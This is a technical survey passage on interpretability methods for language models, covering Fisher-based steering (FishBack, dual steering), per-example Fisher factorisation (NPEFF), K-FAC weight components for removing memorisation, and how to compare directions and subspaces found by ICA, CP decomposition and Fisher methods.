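The last test replaced either the part of the activation inside the subspace or everything outside it. Replacing the inside part with the one from a sentence with a different meaning changed the output by 3.79 nats on average, compared with 0.003 nats when the new part came from a paraphrase. Replacing everything outside the subspace with the different meaning changed the output by 2.04 nats, so a lot of the meaning lies outside the subspace too. The inside part still had the larger effect in all 21 combinations of model and sentence, even though the subspace has only 16 dimensions out of thousands. The test covered only three of the 1,800 sentences, at one layer, and had no random subspace as a control.

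### Fisher's linear discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant solves a similar eigenproblem but uses labelled activations and ignores the model's output. It shares little with Fisher information except the name of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Suppose that a concept is present in one group of activations, with mean μ₊, and absent from another, with mean μ₋. The discriminant is the reading vector w that maximises

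wᵀS_B w / wᵀS_W w, with S_B = (μ₊ − μ₋)(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ.

S_B is the between-class scatter, and S_W, the within-class scatter, adds up the spread of the activations around their own group's mean. Since S_B w always points along μ₊ − μ₋, the solution is

w ∝ S_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives this formula and notes that researchers usually add a multiple of the identity to S_W before inverting it. If the activations in each group spread equally in all directions, the discriminant is just the difference between the means, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

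The discriminant and Fisher-IRG can give completely different directions, because the discriminant finds where a concept is easy to read, while G finds where the model is sensitive to a change. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and the group means differ by 2 along both. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.1 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the later layers use only the second. Then w is proportional to (200, 2), so it points almost exactly along the first coordinate, which separates the groups best. But a step along the first coordinate doesn't change the output, so its score under G is zero.

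The two methods also return different types of vector, since the discriminant's w is a reading vector and Fisher-IRG's v is a writing vector. Tanvir and Zhong use cosine to compare Fisher-IRG's writing vectors with the eigenvectors of the covariance baseline, which are also reading vectors. They found an average cosine of 0.06 to 0.07 between the two subspaces and concluded that Fisher-IRG and the baseline recover different geometry. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces in these models would have an average cosine of about 0.05 to 0.08, so the subspaces are indeed unrelated, but part of the reason may be that the cosine compares reading vectors with writing vectors.

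How well a concept can be separated depends as much on S_W as on the class means. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which studies how language models represent numbers, derives upper and lower bounds on the discriminant's largest eigenvalue for embeddings with the same between-class signal. For T classes, the bounds differ by a factor of (T − 1) times the ratio of S_W's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A strong periodic pattern in the class means therefore does not guarantee that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart.

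Estimating S_W is the main practical difficulty. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) uses the discriminant to study arithmetic in language models, with classes defined by the value of a quantity in each problem. Its analysis in the full activation space has only 0.7 to 2.4 problems per dimension. With so few, some direction nearly always separates the classes by chance. Sampling noise also inflates these eigenvalues, so the paper does not interpret them. In a smaller subspace, it confirms a direction only if the eigenvalue passes a test against 1,000 random shuffles of the labels and the direction passes a test of cross-validated classification accuracy. Fisher-IRG would benefit from a similar shuffle test that randomly swaps members between its two sets of variants.

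### Steering at the last layer

Steering is a more demanding test of Fisher geometry. If G measures side effects correctly, it should help find a step that changes one concept and little else. Park and colleagues derive such a step for the last layer. They start with a linear probe, a reading vector β such that βᵀh predicts whether a concept is present. People often steer by adding a multiple of β to h, which treats a reading vector as a writing vector.

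Their alternative, dual steering, moves the average unembedding row w̄ in a straight line instead:

w̄(h′) = w̄(h) + tβ.

KL(p‖p′) is the gap between the function A and its tangent at h, and its gradient with respect to h′ is w̄(h′) − w̄(h). If h′ has the smallest KL divergence among all activations with the same value of βᵀh′, this gradient must be parallel to β, which is the equation above. This holds for steps of any size. For a small step δ, w̄ changes by Hδ, so δ is proportional to H⁻¹β if H is invertible.

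This minimises the change in the whole distribution, including the change one wants. Changing a concept should also leave everything else alone. After "He is my", for example, changing the gender should move probability from "father" to "mother" without affecting "friend". To show that the method does this, Park and colleagues assume that the concept factorises, meaning that every pair like "father" and "mother" splits its probability in the same proportion. Real predictions satisfy this only approximately, since the odds of "mother" over "father" in a text can be higher than the odds of "queen" over "king".

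In one example, they steered Gemma 3 4B from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Adding β moved a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. In another, they steered the image-and-text model MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs, and adding β temporarily ranked a picture of a cat with a dog first.

### FishBack's steering direction

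Wang and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers, where most steering takes place. They carry the probe back through the Jacobian to get q = Jᵀβ, so that a small step δ changes the concept's score by qᵀδ. They then look for the step that minimises ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = ρ. Setting the derivative of ½δᵀGδ − ν(qᵀδ − ρ) to zero gives Gδ = νq. The shortest solution is δ = νG⁺q, where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and the constraint determines ν:

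δ = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q).

If G is the identity, this is a step along q. At the last layer, J is the identity and the direction becomes H⁻¹β, which is the small-step version of dual steering.

The three-token model with p = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) shows what G⁺ does. Suppose we want to raise the first token's score relative to the third by 0.1, so q = (1, 0). The step (0.1, 0) does this with a KL divergence of 0.0012 nats. The formula gives the step (0.1, 0.082), which reduces the divergence to 0.0004 nats. This step also raises the second token's score, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two likely tokens barely changes.

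For small steps, no other direction can have a lower cost, so experiments are useful mainly for testing larger steps. The method takes up to 30 steps and recalculates q and the direction after each one.

### The comparison on three verb inflections

The experiments used three concepts: changing a verb such as "run" to "runs", to "running" or to "ran". Wang and colleagues steered each model in the contexts they had selected for these verb forms, until the inflected forms held 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the verb forms' combined probability. They measured side effects as the KL divergence between the distributions over all other tokens before and after steering, with each distribution rescaled to sum to one.

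The table shows the median ratio of each method's side effects to FishBack's at the same level of the concept. A ratio above 1 means FishBack had smaller side effects. The results for the two larger models cover only their early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference between group means) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
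| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The five established methods each add a fixed direction, whereas FishBack adapts to every context, so they differ from FishBack in more than the use of G. The last row is the fairest test of the geometry because it removes G but keeps the same q and procedure. Its side effects are 1.3 to 2.5 times as large as FishBack's. However, CAA did better than FishBack in nearly a third of the cases on each model.

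The comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached their targets. On Qwen3-8B, the version with the identity reached only 23% to 36% of its targets, depending on the layer, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack. The ratio of 2.45 is therefore based on 165 of 600 cases.

The measure of side effects also fits the theory poorly. It omits changes from one verb to another, such as from "maintains" to "operates", which a user would notice. Wang and colleagues argue that the omitted part is small because the verb forms have little of the probability in their contexts. But they kept only contexts in which the three most likely verb forms had at least 70% of the probability, so the measure omits most of what the theory minimises.

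They also tried using the last layer's matrix H instead of G at the earlier layers. On the two larger models, H gave a direction almost parallel to q and had side effects similar to the identity's. On GPT-2 Small, H did worse than the identity at three of the four layers. The Jacobian is therefore needed when steering before the last layer.

### The loss of the advantage in deep layers

FishBack's advantage mostly disappears about three quarters of the way through the larger models. After correction for multiple tests, only 1 of 18 comparisons remained significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. On GPT-2 Small, all 18 were significant at layer 11, the deepest one tested.

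Wang and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalues of G, which are closer to equal in the deep layers of the larger models, so there is less to gain from correcting for their differences. Their measurements give this explanation little support. In Llama-3-8B, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is about 4,000 at layer 16, where 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and 3,900 at layer 24. By their formula, a ratio of 3,900 still allows a gain of more than 900-fold.

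Another possible cause is that the experiments did not use the direction G⁺q exactly. To make sure each step advanced the concept, Wang and colleagues fixed the angle between the step and q at 60 degrees for the larger models and about 73 degrees for GPT-2 Small. In the larger models, the calculated directions were typically 41 to 47 degrees from q in the early and middle layers, but only 30 to 35 degrees in the deep ones. The applied step was therefore furthest from the calculated direction in the layers where the advantage disappeared. On GPT-2 Small, the fixed and calculated angles differed by about 10 degrees at most. Repeating the deep-layer experiments with the calculated angle would test this explanation.

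### Other concepts and the choice of contrast

Three verb inflections are a narrow test because each changes only the form of a single next token, and grammar may have a simpler representation than most of the concepts people want to steer. Picozzi tested the same correction more widely, on three steering objectives in 11 models. Before each intervention, Picozzi used G to predict the correction's advantage, meaning how much larger the side effects of an ordinary step would be than those of a corrected step. Over 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of actual to predicted advantage was 0.967. The advantage was largest in the early and middle layers and shrank towards the output.

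In instruction-tuned models, an ordinary step had 8 to 74 times the side effects of the corrected one when used to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 30 to 190 times when used to make the model prefer true statements about capital cities. These ratios are far higher than those Wang and colleagues found, but the models, concepts and measures all differ.

Picozzi also showed that a single steering vector can work across contexts. In each of four models, Picozzi learned one vector per objective from four prompts, using G averaged over four other prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. On eight new prompts, the vectors moved the average preference in the intended direction in all 24 settings. On the four protected prompts, they disturbed the model's behaviour about a sixth to a third as much as ordinary vectors did. A vector that works across prompts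 is closer to a general direction for a concept than one calculated separately for each context, although four protected prompts cover very little of what a model does.

All of these methods depend on a contrast chosen by the researcher. FishBack starts from pairs of tokens and the discriminant starts from labels, so neither can discover a concept that the researcher did not specify. Fisher-IRG requires the researcher to specify less, but its result depends on what counts as a paraphrase. Putting a sentence in the passive voice, for instance, keeps the facts but changes the emphasis, and the method would treat that change as irrelevant.

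The variants with a new meaning have the opposite problem, because they often change several things at once. One of Tanvir and Zhong's examples replaces a doctor with a pharmacist, a clinic with a store and antibiotics with an allergy treatment. The resulting subspace may separate the two sentences well, but it is unclear which of its directions represents the profession and which represents the place. Varying one attribute at a time would make the directions easier to name.

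## Factorising one Fisher matrix per example

Averaging Fisher matrices over many contexts mixes concepts, and Fisher-IRG separates them only if a researcher supplies a suitable contrast. Non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (*NPEFF*, Matena and Raffel, 2023) instead keeps a separate Fisher matrix for every input and factorises the collection with a tensor decomposition. Matena and Raffel first tried it on two text classifiers and an image classifier, then revised it and tested it on small language models in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2026).

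NPEFF needs no labels or paired sentences. However, its components are directions in the model's parameter space, so turning one into an activation direction takes an extra step.

### A Fisher matrix over parameters

Let θ be the list of all the model's parameters. The Fisher matrix for a single input x is

F(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) g_y g_yᵀ, with g_y = ∇_θ log p(y|x),

where y runs over the possible outputs. As with activations, a small step δ in the parameters changes the output by

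KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½δᵀF(x)δ.

Two inputs whose predictions depend on the same parameters in the same way have similar Fisher matrices.

For SmolLM2-360M, the main model in the 2026 experiments, F(x) has about 10¹⁷ entries. They don't need to be stored, because the matrix is a sum of one term per possible output. For a task with ten labels, ten gradients describe it exactly.

### The factorisation

A toy model with two parameters shows why separate matrices help. Suppose that it has two mechanisms, with parameter directions c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (1, 1), and that one input depends on the first mechanism twice as much as another input does:

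F₁ = 2c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]] and F₂ = c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The true directions are at 0 and 45 degrees, but the top eigenvectors of F₁ and F₂ are at 22.5 and 31.7 degrees, so each is a mixture of the two. The top eigenvector of the average of F₁ and F₂ is also a mixture. The eigenvectors of F₁F₂⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [0, 1]] are exactly c₁ and c₂. This is Jennrich's method again, with inputs in place of layers.

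NPEFF does the same for thousands of inputs by minimising

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ sᵢⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ‖², with every sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here cⱼ is a component, with one entry per parameter, and sᵢⱼ is its score on input i. Stacking the matrices Fᵢ gives a parameter × parameter × input tensor, so the factorisation is a CP decomposition with the same vector in its first two modes. Substituting it into the KL formula gives a predicted divergence of ½Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(cⱼᵀδ)², apart from a constant for each input. The scores must not be negative, because a component with a negative score would reduce the predicted divergence.

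If the components are linearly independent, Kruskal's condition requires only that no two of them have proportional scores. But the theorem assumes an exact decomposition, and real Fisher matrices do not have one with 512 components. A fit with that many leaves about 39% of the squared size of the matrices unexplained for movie reviews and 43% for requests to a digital assistant.

Repeated runs test uniqueness more directly. Matena and Raffel ran the decomposition from five random starts and matched up the components. The average cosine between matching parameter vectors was 0.85 for the reviews and 0.91 for the requests. For the scores, it was 0.61 for the reviews and 0.81 for the requests. The score figures matter more because an analyst names a component by looking at the inputs with the highest scores.

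### The algorithm

The computation has five steps:

1. Compute the gradients that make up each Fᵢ. If there are too many possible outputs, use a smaller number of random combinations of them.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection.
3. Scale every Fᵢ to the same size, so that a few inputs with huge gradients do not dominate the fit.
4. Alternate between updating the scores and updating the components.
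5. Recover full parameter directions from the compressed components.

The random projection multiplies each gradient by a matrix A whose entries are mostly zero and otherwise 1 or −1. This has little effect on the fit because the fit uses only inner products between gradients and components, which random projections approximately preserve. On the movie reviews, compressing each gradient to 1,024 numbers gave nearly the same results as compressing it to 65,536.

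The score update is

sᵢⱼ ← sᵢⱼ × (cⱼᵀFᵢcⱼ)/(cⱼᵀF̂ᵢcⱼ),

where F̂ᵢ is the current reconstruction. A score rises if the reconstruction understates the model's sensitivity along cⱼ and falls if it overstates it. Multiplying keeps the scores non-negative, but a score that reaches zero can never recover. To prevent this, Matena and Raffel hold the scores fixed for the first 1,000 steps and train only the components, by gradient descent. They then update both for 3,000 steps.

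After the fit, each component is a short vector b, and infinitely many parameter vectors compress to the same b. Compressed sensing picks one with few large entries by minimising

‖c‖₁ + ‖Ac − b‖²/(2μ),

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and μ sets the balance between the two terms. This recovers the right direction only if a small share of the parameters carries most of it.

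Computing the Fisher matrices is the slowest part. On one A6000 graphics card, it takes 0.5 to 8 seconds per input, compared with about a hundredth of a second or less for an activation. At 8 seconds each, 20,000 inputs would take almost two days. Decomposing the matrices takes between 11 minutes and just over three hours.

### Themes in the components

Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, on four tasks: judging the sentiment of movie reviews (SST2), sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics (YAT), sorting assistant requests into 151 categories (CLINC150), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). They used 512 components for SST2 and CLINC150, and 2,048 for YAT and TriviaQA.

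The highest-scoring inputs often have an obvious theme. One YAT component responds to questions about losing weight quickly, and one TriviaQA component to questions about the year in which someone died. For each task, two people judged whether each of 100 groups of five questions had a common theme. Half the groups contained a component's top questions and half contained random ones. The raters answered "yes" or "maybe" for 78% of the components on YAT and 90% on TriviaQA, compared with 3% and 1% of the random groups.

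These controls show that the raters did not see themes everywhere, which the labelling study in *ICA Lens* could not establish. But random questions are an easy control, because any method that groups similar questions would produce themes. The raters did not see SAE features or groups of questions with similar wording for comparison.

A theme may also describe a component only partly. The model predicted a positive label for all 128 top reviews for one SST2 component, and most of these reviews praised a named actor or director. When Matena and Raffel had the reviews rewritten as negative, the average component score fell from 0.192 to 0.014. When they removed the names instead, it fell to 0.094. But they also wrote new reviews that praised a named director or actor and scored zero on the component.

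### Components tuned to the correct label

Matena and Raffel wanted to find several influences behind a single prediction, including any that the model overrides. They counted components whose top 16 inputs share a correct label but do not all receive the same prediction. Such a component carries information about the right answer that the model does not always follow. The table gives the percentage of components that meet this test. Gradient clustering puts each input into exactly one group according to its gradient.

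| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 15.0 | 1.9 | 20.5 |
| NPEFF on gradients | 14.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SAE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |

The version of NPEFF that needs less compute replaces each Fisher matrix with the gradient for the predicted label. With two labels, this should make no difference. Since p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ = 0, both gradients lie along one line, and after scaling, F(x) is the same whichever one you use. With 151 labels, the predicted label's gradient contains little information about the other labels, and the percentage falls from 20.5 to 1.8.

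The comparison with SAEs is much less fair. Matena and Raffel trained their SAEs only on activations at the last token of the task inputs. The SAEs for SST2 and CLINC150 had 512 directions for a 960-dimensional activation, so they were not even overcomplete. They were also trained on the same activations thousands of times, whereas public SAEs are trained on billions of different ones. The measure also favours methods based on the output, because a feature for a writing style or a place name can be easy to interpret without matching any task label.

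NPEFF also had the highest percentages in GPT-2 Medium and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on the two tasks tested. Its lead over the SAE on YAT was again small, at 4.3% against 2.5% and 1.4% against 0.9%.

### Changing the parameters

To test whether the model uses a component, Matena and Raffel removed most of the overlap between its direction and other components, then moved the parameters along the resulting direction. They divided the average KL divergence on the component's top 16 inputs by the average on random inputs.

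| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| NPEFF on gradients | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |

The top inputs were not unusually sensitive to parameter changes in general, since their Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than average. The gradient version does better here on all four tasks. Its components concentrate on whatever drives the predicted label, so changing them disrupts the prediction more. It is also faster, taking 0.4 seconds per YAT question instead of 3.5. It is the better choice for someone who only wants to disrupt the main drivers of the model's predictions.

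Some selectivity is expected, because NPEFF builds each direction from the gradients of the inputs that score highly on it. The main experiments also tested the components on the inputs used to fit them. The ratios are still good evidence that the directions affect particular groups of inputs, but they do not show that a component changes the behaviour its theme suggests, because any kind of change in the output can produce a high KL divergence.

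### The sentiment classifier

SmolLM2-360M labels 63.8% of the movie reviews correctly without examples in the prompt and 91.6% with six labelled examples. Matena and Raffel asked whether the examples teach the model anything new or only change how it uses what it already computes.

They ran NPEFF on the model without examples and assigned a component to a label if at least 75% of its top 16 reviews had that label. To classify a new review, they added up the scores of the components assigned to each label and chose the label with the larger total. This classifier was right 88.7% of the time and agreed with the six-example model on 89.0% of reviews. With independent errors, the two would agree on about 82%, so they make the same errors more often than expected by chance.

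The result supports the view that the model already had most of the necessary information. However, assigning the components can use thousands of correct labels, so NPEFF is not an easy substitute for a better prompt. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the activations with the same labels would be a useful comparison.

### From a parameter direction to an activation direction

An NPEFF component has an entry for every parameter, so one cannot add it to an activation or compare it with an SAE direction. The structure of gradients suggests a way to convert it into an activation direction. *Backward Lens* (2024) explains that if a weight matrix W turns an input a into z = Wa, the gradient for W at one token is the outer product gaᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to z.

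One could therefore take the entries of c that belong to W, arrange them in the shape of W, and apply a singular value decomposition:

C_W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vector v₁ is a reading vector for the input to W. If W writes to the residual stream, u₁ is a candidate writing vector. When the first term is much larger than the others, a single pair of directions approximately describes the component at that layer. When several terms are similar in size, each term can again be a mixture.

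Compressed sensing complicates this because it relies on a few entries being large, while a rank-one matrix can have many entries of similar size. Averaging the uncompressed gradients of a component's top inputs, with their signs aligned, might give a cleaner matrix. Matena and Raffel do not go beyond the parameter direction, so with either method one would still have to remove v₁ from the activations and check that this affects the component's top inputs more than others.

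Another option is to require low-rank components from the start. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) does this when decomposing gradients of the difference between a network's outputs on two inputs. On a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the components were almost parallel to the true directions. The results on real models are preliminary.

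### Weight components from K-FAC

A cheaper way to get weight components is to average the Fisher matrix over the data and approximate it. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) does this separately for each weight matrix:

F_W ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ],

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The approximation treats the inputs and the gradients as if they varied independently. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it replaces 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries with two matrices of 17 million entries each. If u is an eigenvector of the first factor and v of the second, uvᵀ is a rank-one weight component, and the product of the two eigenvalues measures its average effect on the output.

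In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used these components to study memorisation in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They expected memorised text to depend on components with small eigenvalues, because a component that matters for only a few passages has little effect on average.

They collected activations and gradients from about 20 million tokens and rewrote MLP weight matrices in three late layers as sums of the components uvᵀ. They kept the components with the largest eigenvalues, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The table shows how often the model still recited memorised text exactly. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and the SVD baseline deletes the smallest singular values of the weights.

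| Method | Training passages recited | Famous quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

None of the methods used the quotations for training or tuning, so K-FAC's lead over BalancedSubnet on them is good evidence that it removes memorised text in general. But SVD did about as well without using activations or gradients, so the 7-billion-parameter results give little reason to prefer the Fisher components. In a 1-billion-parameter model, K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the quotations, at 27.7% to 39.6%.

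After the edit, the larger model's scores were 95–106% of the original on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem it wrote out the same reasoning as before, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked the idea with exact Fisher matrices for single layers of small models. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the top 45 or so eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy was near its maximum on ordinary pictures but below 30% on the noise. They found no such separation in the last layer. For a classifier trained on mislabelled pictures, the separation also depended on whether they left those pictures out when computing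 the Fisher matrix.

Unlike NPEFF, K-FAC immediately gives activation directions, because each v is a direction in a layer's input. However, these directions are the principal components of the uncentred activations, so they can mix features. Merullo and colleagues interpret broad bands of the spectrum and do not try to name individual components.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses a K-FAC approximation only to rescale gradients, then looks for sparse components in them. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, 5,000 training examples and 500 components. Only 43 components had top examples whose gradients had an average cosine above 0.1. Moving the weights along one of these, whose average was 0.103, raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. This was the best result from ten combinations of sign and step size, and Rosser did not test random directions as a control.

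Similar Fisher geometry does not guarantee that two parts of a network belong to the same mechanism. In the informal research note *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner grouped rank-one weight components from 20 small networks whose mechanisms were known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to those mechanisms and 0 is chance, grouping by Fisher similarity scored −0.01, grouping by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25, and grouping by how often components were active together scored 0.99.

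## How to compare the outputs of the three methods

ICA, tensor decomposition and Fisher information use different data and return different kinds of object, so their results can disagree without any of them being wrong. The table lists each method's inputs, outputs and open questions.

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Assumes | Leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Activations from one site | Up to d directions, with a score for every token | Independent, non-Gaussian scores | Order, sign and scale; the rotation among Gaussian sources |
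| CP decomposition | An array with three or more indices, such as coordinate × token × layer | k directions, with scores and gains | Fixed directions whose gains vary in different proportions | Order and scale; mixtures of components with proportional gains |
| Top eigenvectors of G | The model's derivatives in a set of contexts | Orthogonal directions, ranked by effect on the next token | Small steps | The rotation among equal eigenvalues; all directions with no effect |
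| Contrast of two Fisher matrices | Inputs that keep a meaning and inputs that change it | A subspace | A contrast that isolates the meaning | The axes within the subspace |
| NPEFF | One Fisher matrix per input | Parameter directions, with a score for every input | Contributions that only add up, never cancel | Order and scale; the matching activation direction |

*Fisher-IRG*, the contrast method in the fourth row, replaces its top eigenvectors with an orthonormal basis of the space they span. This keeps the subspace but discards the individual axes, so comparing the result with a single ICA direction requires a measure that also works for subspaces.

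### An example with three sources

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and each coordinate holds one source, so the true directions are the axes. Source 1 is sparse. It equals 0 with probability 0.9 and ±5 with probability 0.05 each, so its variance is 2.5 and its excess kurtosis is 7. Sources 2 and 3 are Gaussian, with variances that depend on the type of text. Source 2 has variance 1 in condition A (say, code) and 4 in condition B (say, prose), while source 3 has variance 4 in A and 1 in B. Half of the tokens come from each condition.

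PCA on the pooled data cannot find the directions of the three sources, because the variance is 2.5 in every direction. PCA on condition A alone would find them, but only because they happen to be orthogonal and their variances differ in that condition.

ICA on condition A alone finds only source 1. After whitening, sources 2 and 3 are both standard Gaussians, and any rotation of them fits equally well. Pooling the conditions helps. Source 2 now has variance 1 half of the time and variance 4 the other half, so its fourth moment is 3(1² + 4²)/2 = 25.5 and its excess kurtosis is 25.5/2.5² − 3 = 1.08. The same is true of source 3. Their equal mixture (s₂ + s₃)/√2 has variance 2.5 in both conditions, so it is exactly Gaussian and has an excess kurtosis of 0. For any unit vector w,

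kurt(w) = 7w₁⁴ + 1.08(w₂² − w₃²)²,

and this function has its maxima on the three axes. ICA therefore finds all three sources, although sources 2 and 3 are not independent in the pooled data. When one of them has a large variance, the other has a small one.

CP takes the two covariance matrices as slices:

C_A = diag(2.5, 1, 4) and C_B = diag(2.5, 4, 1).

Jennrich's method gives C_B C_A⁻¹ = diag(1, 4, 0.25). The three eigenvalues differ, so CP finds all three sources, and it would do so even if the directions were not orthogonal. Unlike ICA, CP needs tokens labeled by condition. If each source had the same variance in both conditions, C_B C_A⁻¹ would be the identity and CP would find none of the sources, while ICA would still find source 1.

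For the Fisher method, let the output's sensitivity to the three sources be 0, 0.45 and 0.045, so that G = diag(0, 0.45, 0.045). The top eigenvector is source 2, the next is source 3, and source 1 has an eigenvalue of zero. If the output instead depends only on the sum of sources 2 and 3, G has a single non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector (0, 1, 1)/√2, so the method returns a mixture of the two. It can't distinguish source 1 from the difference between sources 2 and 3, because neither affects the output.

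ICA on condition A gives direction 1, and the top eigenvector of G is direction 2. The cosine between them is zero. Both directions are real, but ICA finds direction 1 because its distribution is unusual, while G picks out direction 2 because it influences the next token. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show which method works better.

### Matching directions by cosine

A best-match comparison pairs each direction from one method with the direction from the other that has the largest absolute cosine with it. The absolute value is necessary because ICA does not determine the signs of its directions. The mixture (0, 1, 1)/√2 has a best-match cosine of 0.71 with the CP components.

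Best-match cosines need a baseline, because a larger dictionary tends to give higher ones by chance. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.03. But the best match for a random direction among 30,000 others typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

Several directions can also share the same best match. One-to-one matching prevents this by pairing each direction with a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. Paulo and Belrose used it to compare SAEs from different random starts. The cosines fell into two groups, high for features with close counterparts and low for "orphans", whose assigned partners were largely unrelated to them. The choice between best-match and one-to-one matching may matter little for SAEs of equal size. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from the first to the second, the sets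 of matched features had an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice matters more when comparing different methods, since a one-to-one pairing of 768 ICA components with 30,000 SAE features leaves most of the SAE features without a partner.

Researchers often count two features as the same if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. This threshold is far above chance but allows an angle of 45 degrees between the features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, which includes a feature only if its reading and writing vectors both match those of the same partner feature with cosines above 0.7.

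The cosine between two vectors depends on the coordinates. The writing vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.10. Shrinking that axis tenfold instead gives a cosine of 0.995. With compensating changes to the weights, the model behaves identically in all three cases.

Comparing a reading vector with a writing vector can be just as misleading. Suppose two components have writing vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 0.1), which are about 6 degrees apart. The reading vector for the first component must have a dot product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂, so it is (1, −10). Its cosine with a₁ is only 0.10, although both vectors belong to the same component. If ICA supplied the reading vector and an SAE supplied the writing vector, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the methods had found different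 components.

A safer comparison uses the scores. If w and u are the reading vectors of two components and C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between their scores is

wᵀCu / √(wᵀCw × uᵀCu).

This correlation is the same in all coordinate systems. For SAE features, whose scores are not linear in the activation, one can calculate the correlation directly from the scores on a sample of tokens.

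Eigenvectors of G are writing vectors and come without scores. One can give any writing vector v a matching reading vector:

w = C⁻¹v / (vᵀC⁻¹v).

This choice transforms correctly when the coordinates change. It also returns exactly ICA's reading vector when applied to a writing vector from a full set of ICA components, so the two methods can be compared directly.

### Comparing subspaces

Two methods can find the same plane even if none of their individual directions match. Principal angles measure how closely the subspaces align. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to those already used.

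The projection overlap condenses the angles into one number. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, define it as

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)/k,

where k is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller one and 0 if they are orthogonal. In the three-source example, the sum and the difference of sources 2 and 3 each have a best-match cosine of 0.71 with the true directions. Together they span the same plane as the true directions, so the overlap is 1. The plane of sources 1 and 2 and the plane of sources 2 and 3 share one direction, which gives an overlap of 0.5.

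The overlap between two subspaces doesn't depend on the choice of basis within each subspace, but it does depend on the coordinates of the activation space, because it uses angles. It also needs a baseline, because two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d. This average is 0.004 for 16 dimensions out of 4,096, but 0.5 when k is half of d.

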